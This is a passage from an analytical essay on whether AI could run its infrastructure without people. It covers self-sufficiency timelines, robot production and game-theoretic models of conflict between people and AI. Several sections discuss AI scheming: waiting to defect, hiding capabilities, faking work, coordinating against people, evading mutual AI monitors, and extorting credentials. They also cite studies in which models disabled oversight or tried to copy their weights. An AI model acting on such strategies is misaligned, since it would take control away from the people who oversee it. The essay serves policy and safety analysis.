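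People also retain physical access, since technicians do most repairs and can disconnect a machine without going through its software. But Facebook's outage showed that this access can depend on digital systems. A door that opens only when a central computer approves a badge gives people less control than one with a mechanical key.

Control over credentials shows more evidence of erosion. Amazon employees said that AI tools received their operators' permissions, and two incidents happened without the usual second approval. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face's systems, which shows that agents can obtain access nobody meant to give them. Neither case involved an agent taking a company's master credentials, which can create or cancel all the others. As long as only people hold the master credentials, they can withdraw an agent's access afterwards. That becomes harder if agents also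 manage the system that issues credentials, because they could then create new ones for themselves.

The ability to work without the automation is probably eroding fastest, although most of the evidence is indirect. Engineers who direct agents write less code themselves and have far more to review than before. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that such skill can fade within months, though it examined a very different task. Ordinary automation caused Amazon's 2025 outage, and the company's engineers had no procedure for part of it, so AI isn't the only reason people face systems they have never had to restart.

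In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand, while much of the control software was still unusable. They could do this because the equipment still had manual switches and the staff knew how to use them. A cloud company could test how much it depends on AI by having a team restore a service with every AI tool switched off, then repeating the exercise a year later to see whether it takes longer.

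## When AI could maintain its infrastructure without people

A company can learn how much it needs its AI by restoring a service with every AI tool switched off. The opposite exercise would be to have the AI systems carry on without people, in which case most data centers today would stop within days.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defined self-sufficient AI in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first the systems might fit more copies onto the chips they already had. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centers and power plants. In the long run they would also need new science as easily accessible materials and energy ran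 out.

The definition depends on what AI is doing as well as what it could do. If AI could run every power plant but people still ran them, the AI systems might not be able to take over in time. Cotra doubts this gap between ability and use would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and their suppliers want to automate their own work.

### Removing the people and removing the machines

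Cotra divided the road to self-sufficiency into stages in April, in *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026). Her method is to imagine a sector of the economy losing all its human workers, then to imagine it losing its AI instead, and to compare the damage. If $Y$ is the sector's output, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{people}}=1-\frac{Y_{\text{AI alone}}}{Y_{\text{both}}}\qquad L_{\text{AI}}=1-\frac{Y_{\text{people alone}}}{Y_{\text{both}}}$$

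AI reaches adequacy in a sector when $L_{\text{people}}$ first drops below 100%, so that machines alone can produce something, however slowly. It reaches parity when $L_{\text{AI}}$ exceeds $L_{\text{people}}$. It reaches supremacy when $L_{\text{people}}$ turns negative, meaning that output would rise if the people left. AI has already reached supremacy in chess, where a computer wins more games per dollar without a human partner.

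The two losses need not add up to 100%. In Cotra's farming example, yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers had to give up their tractors and harvesters and work like medieval peasants. If the farmers disappeared, the tractors would go unused and yields would fall by 100%. The losses would add up to more than 190% because most of the harvest depends on both the farmer and the tractor, so it counts in both losses. They would add up to 100% only if people and machines worked side by side without affecting each other, and to less than 100% if each could do most of the other's work.

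A large loss from removing AI is therefore no evidence that AI could manage alone. METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Cotra estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the researchers must be working perhaps ten times as fast, since progress also depends on computing power, which AI assistance doesn't multiply. Removing AI might cut Anthropic's progress roughly in half, while removing people might still stop it completely. On these numbers, AI research would reach parity only when AI working alone could sustain about half the present pace.

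Nobody is likely to run this test when it would be most informative. Cotra points out that a company has no reason to hand its research to AI systems that can barely do it, so AI systems could pass the point of adequacy without anyone noticing.

### Cotra's dates

Cotra applies the three thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything needed to make and run AI, including chips, chip factories, factory equipment and power plants. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives her median dates for parity. The table lists them next to her rougher estimates. It places production adequacy and supremacy only by order, since adequacy has to come before parity and supremacy after it.

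| Threshold | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | By about 2028, and possibly already reached in April 2026 | Before mid-2032 |
| Parity | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | Within about a year of parity | After mid-2032 |

Cotra expects production to follow research closely because research supremacy should yield AI systems that learn physical skills from far less data. According to Planned Obsolescence, the remaining work would mainly be putting AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Redwood Research's median dates are early 2031 for research and late 2034 for production, though the production date also requires AI to reach parity at winning wars.

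Events since April have made the research dates look too late. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect 2027 to be the year when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers, a milestone close to research parity. But Ege Erdil, who debated one of them in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), gives only about a 20% chance of AI being more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median for full automation is 2040. Faster research would also bring the production dates forward by less than the research dates, because somebody still has to pour concrete and assemble robots.

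AI that can keep production going without people might still not be self-sufficient, because its chips could fail faster than it replaces them. But the required rate of production may be low. If 4% of installed chips fail each year, and factories normally make half as many new chips a year as are already installed, AI working alone would need only 8% of normal output to keep the number of chips steady. Chip production could therefore fall by 92% without people and the AI population would not shrink, provided the machines also maintained their own robots and power plants.

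In January, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%. They debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk.

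### Hands and minds

Lee is pessimistic partly because sidewalk delivery robots have spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the interview, he wrote about Starship, whose wheeled robots delivered lunches at a university, and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though they already worked and nothing about them needed to be invented. Lee suspects that maintenance and repair costs, together with thin profits, have held them back.

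A robot would need much more to replace a technician, including capable hands. Human hands have many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which Lee considers much harder for a robot than dancing. Cotra agrees that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful, but thinks they are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies, as she thinks self-driving cars were.

The current evidence slightly favors her view. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) cites the company Physical Intelligence, whose robots have done high-precision tasks with simple grippers because better software made up for crude hardware. Erdil, who is cautious about dates, expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. On the other side, Tesla is giving its Optimus robot roughly 50 actuators, the parts that produce movement, in each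 hand, which would be a strange expense if grippers were enough. Mistakes also matter less in folding laundry than in maintaining servers, where a badly fitted coolant hose can ruin the machine.

Lee says that if robots were cheap and reliable but clumsy, people could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs and still get most tasks done, so his own argument doesn't depend on robots having dexterous hands.

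### Wear and repair

He puts more weight on durability. A prototype robot may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. If an elbow motor wears out every week and the robot has to go back to the factory, no business will want it.

Shipment figures, the most common statistic about humanoid robots, don't show whether robots could maintain AI infrastructure without people. AgiBot, the largest maker, told Global Times that building a prototype, mass-producing it and maintaining it over the long term are "entirely separate challenges" (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). *The global humanoid robot index*, from the trade website HumanoidMegaHub, reports a 99.9% success rate for RoboForce's robots. Even at that rate, a robot that performed one task a minute around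 the clock would fail more than once a day on average, and a person or another machine would have to deal with each failure.

Frequent breakdowns matter much less if robots can repair one another. Suppose each robot works for seven days and then needs a day of another robot's time. At any moment an eighth of the robots are broken and another eighth are fixing them, so three-quarters are free for other work. An AI system with no people to compete against could accept that loss, but a company might still prefer a human technician to such a robot. That preference matters because Cotra's definition requires the robots to be in place before the people are gone. Lee's objection is strongest as a reason why companies might never build the fleet.

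### The number of bodies

Cotra asked Lee whether one should simply extend the trend once robots had adequate bodies and output was doubling every year. Lee accepted doing so for manufacturing costs but not for repair. He also said it would be a sign he was wrong if the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, began to grow rapidly.

By that standard, the evidence from 2026 counts against his forecast. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, four times the average quarterly pace of 2025, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), a Russian news report. In November the Chinese company PrimeBOT said it had made 5,000 consumer robots in two weeks, Zhang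 (2026) reports in *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. That could mean output is accelerating sharply, or it could have been a short burst.

However, the counts are unreliable. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one estimate of 19,100 robots worldwide, Counterpoint's of more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's of more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) quotes the head of another Chinese industry body as saying more than 40,000. The robots' current uses are a bigger problem for anyone extending the trend. Some are on trial factory lines, but HumanoidMegaHub reports that theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. Growth in uses such as greeting visitors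 is weak evidence about robots that maintain substations.

The number of robots needed depends heavily on how long they last. A fleet of constant size has to replace a share of its robots every year equal to one divided by their lifetime in years. For a fleet of 10 million, and counting only robots that are beyond repair:

| How long a robot lasts | New robots needed each year |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 million |
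| 1 year | 10 million |
| 1 month | 120 million |
| 1 week | 520 million |

Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough to create enormous demand at the end of 2027. They think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly make 5 to 10 million. The tightest limit is the supply of reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. If today's entire supply went to humanoids, it would be enough for about 500,000 a year. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

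A fleet of 10 million is possible in the early 2030s if the robots last for years, but impossible if they last for weeks. Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype with human abilities and a fleet of 100 million or more. That looks too slow if demand is as strong as Denain and Rivière suppose, but their timeline starts only once the robots are useful.

### Chip factories

Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishing but leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan have unwritten know-how, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. AI Impacts makes the same argument.

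Cotra answers that companies could train AI on this knowledge while the experts are still there, since automating their work would be profitable. She adds that a sufficiently capable AI could learn as the experts' predecessors did, by reading, trying things, doing badly at first and improving. The thought experiment is also a somewhat unfair test of her forecast, because it removes the experts without warning, while she expects AI to have worked beside them for years.

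The participants also disagreed about whether anyone would pay for that training. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that a chip factory with no workers would be hugely profitable. Lee wasn't sure, because the owner would save some salaries but wouldn't make many more chips unless workers were what limited the factory's speed. Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and trained workers are scarce wherever a new factory opens.

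Chip factories are already among the most automated workplaces. In the newest ones, vehicles on overhead tracks carry wafers from machine to machine, and people rarely touch them. Yet TSMC employs more than 80,000 people. This supports Lee's guess that the routine tasks are mostly gone and that the remaining work is repair, troubleshooting and knowing what to do when a machine behaves oddly. It also means that the next steps in automation are the hard ones. Cotra would like someone to map what people and machines each do at TSMC and at every other step, and to track how that changes over time. If her dates are right, the human share of the work should shrink visibly within a few years.

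Companies further up the supply chain have less incentive to automate. As Collier pointed out, a quartz mine or a maker of pump seals earns far less from automation than a chip factory does. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this, just as a single language model learned to write essays, code and answer history questions without a separate project for each. If she is wrong, thousands of small suppliers would each need their own reason to automate, and AI would not be self-sufficient until the slowest had done so.

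### Routes without robots

Self-sufficient AI might not need humanoid robots. Cotra can imagine very capable AI systems directing laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way, but he thinks it could take a new kind of technology and decades of development. He compares the problem to flight, where airplanes outdo birds in many respects but engineers are nowhere near building something as efficient as a bird that can also land on a branch.

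This route depends on how quickly an intelligence far beyond human experts could invent physical technology, so robot statistics don't bear on it. Cotra and Lee disagree about that speed more than about anything they could look up. AI's recent proofs in mathematics help only a little in estimating it, because mathematics doesn't require waiting for experiments such as growing cell cultures. Still, Cotra finds it hard to assign this route a very low probability, which partly explains why her median differs from Lee's.

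### AI that directs human workers

Both of them expect a weaker milestone well before full self-sufficiency, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI system tells them what to do. The workers wouldn't have to be specialists, because the AI would supply the expertise. Lee thinks this could be possible in principle a decade or more before robots can replace people at reasonable cost, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Workers in many warehouses have put up with a mild version for decades, with software telling them through a headset which shelf to go to next.

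Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people it would take to maintain AI's infrastructure. Cotra asked whether millions of robots and only thousands of humans might be enough. Lee said no and suggested tens of millions of people, then added that he didn't know whether the figure was millions or hundreds of millions. Cotra also guesses that it takes tens of millions today, so their dispute is about how far the number could fall.

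Lee's reason is geography. A robot may do 99% of a job, but someone has to be there for the other 1%, whether at a mine in Chile, up a telephone pole or in a crawl space full of cables. If $W$ is the number of full-time workers needed today, $a$ the share of the work that machines take over, $K$ the number of places that need somebody nearby, and $c$ the number of people needed to cover each place, the total is at least

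$$\max\big[(1-a)W,\;cK\big]$$

Suppose the AI stack needs 30 million workers today and machines take over 99% of their work. The remaining work would occupy only 300,000 people full time. But if it is spread over a million places that each need three people to cover all shifts, it would take 3 million people, who would spend most of their time waiting. More automation wouldn't reduce that number until it removed the last human task at some of the places.

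The number of places could be much smaller, though, because today's supply chains serve 8 billion people and an AI population could do without most of them. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips made over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. A population of a few million would need far fewer chips, and perhaps one mine for each material instead of dozens. Chip factories are harder to scale down, because even a small output requires nearly the full range of machines and chemicals.

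Cotra's figure of thousands still looks too low for any technology close to today's. Denain and Rivière calculate that assembling 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers, not counting those who make the parts. With only thousands of people, robots would have to do almost all of that work. The first AI population able to get by with directed human labor would more plausibly need a few million people. Reducing that number to thousands would require most of what full self-sufficiency requires.

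### How many people would have to refuse

The dispute over how many people AI would need matters more for human leverage than the date of full independence, because people could lose most of their leverage while AI still needed some of them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states and economies have served human interests only because they couldn't function without human participation. By that argument, an AI economy that needed only a thousand people would have little reason to serve the other 8 billion.

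A refusal to work stops an AI system only if too few willing people remain. If $N$ people could do the work and $M$ are needed, the share who must refuse is more than

$$1-\frac{M}{N}$$

| Invented case | Able to do the work | Needed | Share who must refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, before much automation | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20% |
| A few specialists are left | 1,200 | 1,000 | 17% |
| AI can direct almost anyone, and needs many | 1 billion | 30 million | 97% |
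| AI can direct almost anyone, and needs few | 1 billion | 1,000 | 99.9999% |

Skill matters more than numbers in a strike. A thousand irreplaceable experts would have as much power to stop the machines as 80,000 did, and they could organize more easily. Once almost anyone can do a technician's work adequately by following instructions through an earpiece, a strike is hopeless even if the AI needs 30 million people. People would have far more leverage in Lee's scenario, where the last human jobs involve using very specific knowledge to fix a machine at night, than in Cotra's, where unskilled workers follow instructions.

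If maintaining the infrastructure took 30 million workers, nobody could hire or coerce them in secret. They would need food, housing and doctors, so the AI system, or the company or government behind it, would need a functioning society that tolerated the arrangement. A thousand workers could live on one guarded site. Cotra says that once the requirement falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious concern. She also thinks AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for important physical tasks, so precautions taken only after AI became fully self-sufficient would come too late.

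She would like to track how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems. Such a count would be informative about leverage only if it also recorded how many other people could take over each remaining job with an AI system telling them what to do.

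## How a shifting balance changes what each side has reason to do

If AI needs fewer people each year, people's bargaining position weakens even while the current terms are good, so they may have reason to end the arrangement early. An AI system with aims of its own may have reason to behave well until it can manage without people.

### Why the weakening side may act first

War destroys things, so two countries that know each other's strength should both prefer some peaceful division to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explained why they may fight anyway. Suppose one country is growing stronger. It would like to promise its neighbor to keep to today's terms, since that might prevent an attack. But the neighbor knows that the country will gain by demanding more once it is stronger, and that no court can stop it. The neighbor may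 therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

This is a commitment problem. The weakening country can have reason to fight because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion and neither side misjudges the other's motives. In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody would have believed that it would keep its word once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

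Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one step by more than the two sides save by not fighting. For example, if a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a very patient country fights when its rival's chance of winning is about to jump by more than 25 percentage points. If the jump is smaller, the rising country can offer enough to keep the peace.

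### A two-stage example

We can apply the hospital's numbers from the bargaining example to people as a whole. People and the AI side together produce 100, and people get 65. A later stage will count three times as much as the present one because it lasts longer.

If people cut the AI side off now, they get 40 at first. Once they have rebuilt the old methods and found substitutes, they get 80 per unit, for a total of 40 + 3 × 80 = 280.

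If they keep the deal, they get 65 now. By the later stage they have lost their fallback, which is worth 0, and the AI side can get 60 without them. Under the Nash split, people get half of the remaining 40, which is 20. Their total is 65 + 3 × 20 = 125. If $x$ is their later share, they should keep the deal only when

$$65+3x>280$$

or when $x$ is above about 72.

Some deals would leave both sides better off than a cutoff. If people got 80 in the later stage and the AI side got 20, people's total would be 305 and the AI side's would be 95. The AI side's total would be only 40 if people cut it off now and it could earn only 10 per unit alone. But when the later stage arrives, the AI side can get 60 by itself, so it won't accept 20, even if it promised to.

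The AI side can't solve this by giving people more in advance, either. Even if it gave them all of its 35 now, and later settled for the 60 it could get alone, their total would be 100 + 3 × 40 = 220, less than the 280 they could secure by separating now. Powell's condition gives the same answer. Waiting raises what the AI side can secure alone from 40 to 180, a shift of 140. Keeping the deal produces 400 in all, which is only 80 more than the combined 320 the sides could secure by separating now (280 for people and 40 for the AI side). The deal fails because the shift is larger than this surplus.

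### What the example assumes

This result depends largely on life without AI rising to 80. Even if people could keep their 65 forever, their total would be only 260, so in this example they would want to leave. Suppose instead that life without AI stayed at 40. A cutoff would then give them a total of 160, so they would much rather have 65 forever, but they would still leave if they expected only 20 later. To keep them, the AI side would have to give them all 100 now, since 100 + 3 × 20 is exactly 160.

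The example also holds the joint value at 100. If AI made the work far more valuable, people could accept a smaller fraction of that value. They would get their 72 once the joint value reached about 204, if the AI side's 60 stayed the same. The example treats people as a single party that knows how far its position will fall. A real government would have to guess how far, and many of the people who gain from AI this year would oppose a cutoff.

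Nobody enforces agreements in the example. This assumption poorly fits a hospital and an AI company, which can sign a ten-year contract with a price cap and go to court over it. It better fits two governments, or people and an AI system strong enough to ignore courts.

Finally, the cutoff has to resolve the commitment problem. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the theory of preventive war doesn't specify how fighting does this. The same objection applies to a cutoff, because people who switch off one generation of AI still know how to build the next. If another country keeps its systems running, those who acted first bear the losses from the cutoff and face the same choice again a few years later, probably from a weaker position.

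### Why an AI might wait

An AI system with aims that people would reject has reason to cooperate for as long as it needs their chips, power and repairs. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky compares this to the period before a revolution, when people mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks on the government until they see a chance to act together. In the meantime the AI systems mostly behave themselves, so companies build more of them and give them more to do.

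Good conduct while a model is dependent is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Suppose one model in ten is behaving well only until its dependence ends. If such a model acts exactly like the others in the meantime, a perfect record leaves the chance that a given model is waiting at 10%. If a waiting model gives itself away once in every thousand tasks, on average, a clean record over a thousand tasks lowers that chance to about 4%. The record is informative only to the extent that a waiting model would slip, and a capable one would presumably be most careful where a slip would do it the most harm.

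Waiting also gives an AI a reason to hide what it can do. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that people halt an AI when its later independence and bargaining power would be greatest. If so, the systems that could gain the most independence and power have the most reason to seem less capable than they are. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects people and AI systems to misjudge each other, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure.

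Waiting can be a mistake for the AI too, because its operator might retrain it, replace it with a model that has different aims, or finish a better off switch. The AI would then be the weakening side, and the commitment problem would give it a reason to act early.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds that the choice depends on how patient the AI is, how likely people are to shut it down, and what a confrontation would cost. In one case the AI values each step of time 1% less than the one before and has a 1% chance of being shut down at each step. If each step of running is worth 1 to it, cooperating is worth

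$$\frac{1}{1-0.99\times0.99}\approx50$$

Running forever with no threat of shutdown would be worth 100, so an AI sure of winning would act.

Reverse dependence can make cooperating the better choice for the AI. If its machines would stop 30 steps after it defeated the people who maintain them, winning would be worth only 26, less than cooperating. The AI would have to last about 70 steps alone before winning was worth more. But if the chance of shutdown at each step were 5%, cooperating would be worth only 17, and lasting 19 steps alone would be enough to make winning better. A risk of shutdown that good conduct doesn't lower can therefore encourage the behavior it is supposed to prevent.

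### Whether AI systems have such aims, and whether they share them

All of this applies only to an AI that wants something. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the usual informal and mathematical arguments that capable AI systems would resist being switched off, and finds that these arguments need substantial extra assumptions and evidence. That is a fair criticism of the calculation above, which assumes that the AI values running.

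Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, think the evidence supports the opposite view. They cite two studies in which versions of Claude and GPT-4 learned that systems with different goals would replace them. Some models deliberately made small mistakes, tried to disable oversight or tried to copy what they took to be their own weights. Researchers staged these situations, and in one study the models were pursuing objectives given in their instructions. The results show that models could work out such a strategy, but not that a model in a hospital has a lasting plan of its own.

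If AI systems have aims, those aims may also differ. A model that wants something its rivals don't would have reason to report them, especially while people control the chips they all need. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AI systems doesn't help if they are willing to coordinate against people. That is true by definition, but he assumes such coordination in order to ask what would follow, and the dispute is over whether it would happen. Copies of one model could coordinate most easily, so a world that runs mainly on two or three models has fewer independent rivals than its number of AI products suggests.

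*Human-AI Mutualism* includes a model of what happens when AI systems monitor one another. An aligned AI hands over resources that a misaligned one keeps for its own goal. Call that amount $x_a$. Monitors catch a misaligned AI with probability $q$, at a cost to it of $\sigma$, so cheating pays when $\sigma q<x_a$. If the monitors come from the same population, they become less reliable as the share of misaligned systems, $z$, grows:

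$$q=q_0(1-z)$$

Suppose a system gains 10 by cheating and loses 50 if caught, and monitors catch half of all cheaters when every monitor is honest. Cheating then loses on average as long as fewer than 60% of the systems are misaligned, and the misaligned ones die out. Above 60%, they take over. In this model, AI monitors work well until the misaligned share passes 60%, then stop working altogether, and people who look only at the number of cheaters caught might not see the failure coming.

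### What reverse dependence restrains

An AI system that needs people has a strong reason not to kill them, but it could harm them in other ways.

| What the AI might do | What it would still need from people | How much that need restrains it |
|---|---|---|
| Kill everyone | Nothing, or it would stop too | Strongly, until it can maintain its own machines |
| Seize control and keep human workers | Their labor, willing or forced | Partly, and less as it needs fewer of them |
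| Extort concessions | Working machines during the dispute | It limits the demand more than the attempt |
| Gain influence slowly | Customers and officials who keep relying on it | Hardly at all |

Planned Obsolescence points out that if an AI killed everyone before it was self-sufficient, it would destroy itself too. Byrnes imagines an exception, in which enough robots and power survive for the AI to rebuild slowly.

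AI systems could seize control while they still needed human workers. Occupying armies have often kept factories and railways running with workers who wanted them gone, so a need for labor protects people's lives better than their freedom. Karnofsky thinks people shouldn't take much comfort in being able to unplug the servers. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year, a number equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Those copies could persuade or threaten people into renting property for them. They could also fake their work, so that a company believed its servers were earning money while the AI systems used them as a headquarters.

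He concedes that if people noticed, they could attack or shut down the few sites that hold most of the servers. That is the best reply to him, because a hidden site is small and can run only a limited number of agents. One megawatt can power about 50 eight-chip machines. Running Kimi K3, they would produce about a million tokens per second, enough for 20,000 agents writing 50 tokens per second each. Hundreds of millions of agents would need the large data centers that people can find. Still, 20,000 tireless experts could do great damage without necessarily outnumbering anyone, for example with a biological weapon. Reverse dependence therefore protects people much better against a large AI workforce than against a small one with a dangerous skill.

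Extortion leaves both sides running. Suppose an AI that handles triage for a whole region demands a data center that nobody else can switch off. If people can find and stop its machines, it can't gain by demanding more than they would lose in an outage. But granting this demand would remove that limit on the next one. Finland faced a similar problem in 1939, when the Soviet Union asked for some small islands. According to Fearon, the Finns were reluctant largely because they couldn't trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more. So people have good reason to refuse a demand for independent power, credentials or machines, even when granting it seems to give up little. A demand for money is less dangerous, unless the AI uses the money to buy those same things.

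### Influence that grows without a confrontation

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence over states, markets and culture without any hostile AI or sudden jump in ability. Each step, such as a company replacing workers to save money, follows from ordinary incentives. Reverse dependence offers little protection here, because the AI systems never do anything that would make people want to cut them off.

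A result in bargaining theory makes this more worrying. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over land that is itself a source of military power, so every concession strengthens the other side and leads to another demand. As long as each concession shifts power only slightly, the weakening state never fights, because at every step conceding is just as good for it as fighting, and it can give up a great deal this way. A hospital might similarly stop its manual drills one year, drop its outside audit the next, and then let the software order tests without a nurse's approval. Each time, the hospital could be right that a dispute would do more harm than the concession.

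*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique published in 2026, notes that such scenarios combine gradual disempowerment with uninterrupted technological progress. That combination is open to doubt because the institutions that supposedly decay also keep chip factories supplied and contracts enforceable. If they failed badly, AI would stop improving and might stop running. This objection works well against scenarios that end in social collapse but less well against Kulveit and colleagues, because courts and power grids could function perfectly while serving fewer and fewer people's interests.

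Slow change also gives people time to respond, although it gives them no obvious moment to begin. People still vote, own companies and write laws. Kulveit and colleagues themselves think people could avoid the outcome, but expect that to take regulation, international coordination and new research.

### Trade as a basis for peace

Salib and Goldstein start from a world where the law treats AI systems as property. An owner has reason to replace a model whose goals only partly match the owner's, and the model has reason to resist. In their model of the conflict, people and AI systems each get 3,000 if they leave each other alone. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

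One proposed remedy is to let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. A promise never to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts could enforce small deals, such as trading a vaccine design for computing time. If each deal gives each side 3 units of value, then after 1,667 deals each has more than it could have won by attacking. Peace would last because both sides expected to keep trading.

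That calculation leaves out impatience. The paper says in a note that discounting would generally just require more deals, but this is true only for a very patient party. If a party values each deal a fraction $r$ less than the one before, an endless series of deals worth 3 each has a total value of $3/r$, which exceeds 5,000 only when $r$ is below 0.06%. At higher rates, no number of deals is enough. These numbers are only illustrative, and the limit would be 6% if each deal were worth 300. A small chance at each step that the other side attacks or no longer needs to trade has the same effect as impatience.

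People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AI were better at every task. An AI that cared only about finding prime numbers and was short of chips might hire people to maintain its server racks so that it could use all its computing to find primes. It could pay them in energy or medicine, which it needed less. As they acknowledge, the argument fails if the AI is short of energy, because people use energy too. Even where the argument holds, it doesn't guarantee good pay. *Human-AI Mutualism* derives a bargaining version of an economic result in which wages converge to the cost of the computing that could replace the worker.

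The more basic objection is the commitment problem. Salib and Goldstein's game offers the same gains in every round, but people worry about a future in which AI gains less from dealing with them. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings can't make them cooperate, because the loser doesn't get another round. Salib and Goldstein can answer that their traders don't want to shoot, since they can't trade with a dead partner. That answer works as long as trade is worth more to them than taking the other side's resources, but the traders can foresee when it no longer will be.

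Peace can also leave one side with a very bad deal. In another of their examples, war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each expects 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that. If the AI side's chance of winning rose to 90%, people could expect only 8% from a war. Both sides would still prefer some peaceful splits to war, but such a split might leave people with as little as 9%.

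Salib and Goldstein accept that legal rights could help an AI gather the resources to stop needing people. They would attach duties to the rights, such as reporting how it uses its computing power and not improving itself without human oversight. They also recommend granting rights early, as a sacrifice that shows people intend to cooperate. If today's models have no aims of their own, this would not reassure them, although a later model might read about it.

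### Remedies that change the payoffs

A remedy that relies only on a promise fails for the reason Fearon gave. A remedy that changes what each side could get alone can work even if neither trusts the other. The table shows the effects of several remedies in the two-stage example. Cutting off the AI now gives people 160 if life without AI stays at 40, or 280 if they can build a substitute worth 80.

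| What people have in the later stage | Their later share | Their total if they wait |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback, and the AI side can get 60 alone | 20 | 125 |
| Parts of the supply chain that reduce the AI side's 60 to 10 | 45 | 200 |
| The same parts and a fallback worth 60 | 75 | 290 |
| A fallback worth 80 | 80 | 305 |
| A rival provider that leaves them with 80 | 80 | 305 |

A good fallback is enough by itself to remove the need to act early, because people can collect 65 now and still leave later with 80. In this example, maintaining the fallback is worthwhile if it costs less than 25 over both stages. That could pay for manual drills, older software and some staff who would otherwise be unnecessary. A poor fallback worth only 30 would help much less, raising people's later share from 20 to 35 and leaving their total at 170, well below 280.

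Using several providers costs less, but they might all become unavailable together. If the probability of that is $r$, people's expected total is 305 − 180$r$, which is above 280 only if $r$ is less than about 14%. The probability might be higher than that for three companies that rent from the same host or build on the same open model.

The AI side can get less by acting alone if people keep control of parts of the chain, such as master credentials, chip factories or the repair of power equipment. Salib and Goldstein suggest a law that would stop AI systems from getting better at certain tasks where people still have the advantage. They also propose an emergency system that could cripple the production of advanced chips, which would hurt AI far more than people. Neither this system nor an off switch would have to be certain to work, because even a fair chance that an attack would fail makes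 attacking less attractive.

An AI company might accept such limits willingly. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving up some of its new strength if doing so prevents an attack. In the two-stage example, the AI side gets only 40 after a cutoff. With the human-held parts and a fallback worth 60, it gets 35 now and 25 per unit later, for a total of 110.

Competition works against these limits. A company that replaces its last human technicians has lower costs than one that keeps them, and a country that protects human jobs in its chip industry may fall behind one that doesn't. The people in the remaining jobs also have their own interests. An AI side that depended on 1,000 engineers could pay each of them $10 million a year. The total would be $10 billion a year, less than Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing. If the engineers accepted, keeping humans in those jobs would protect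 only the engineers.

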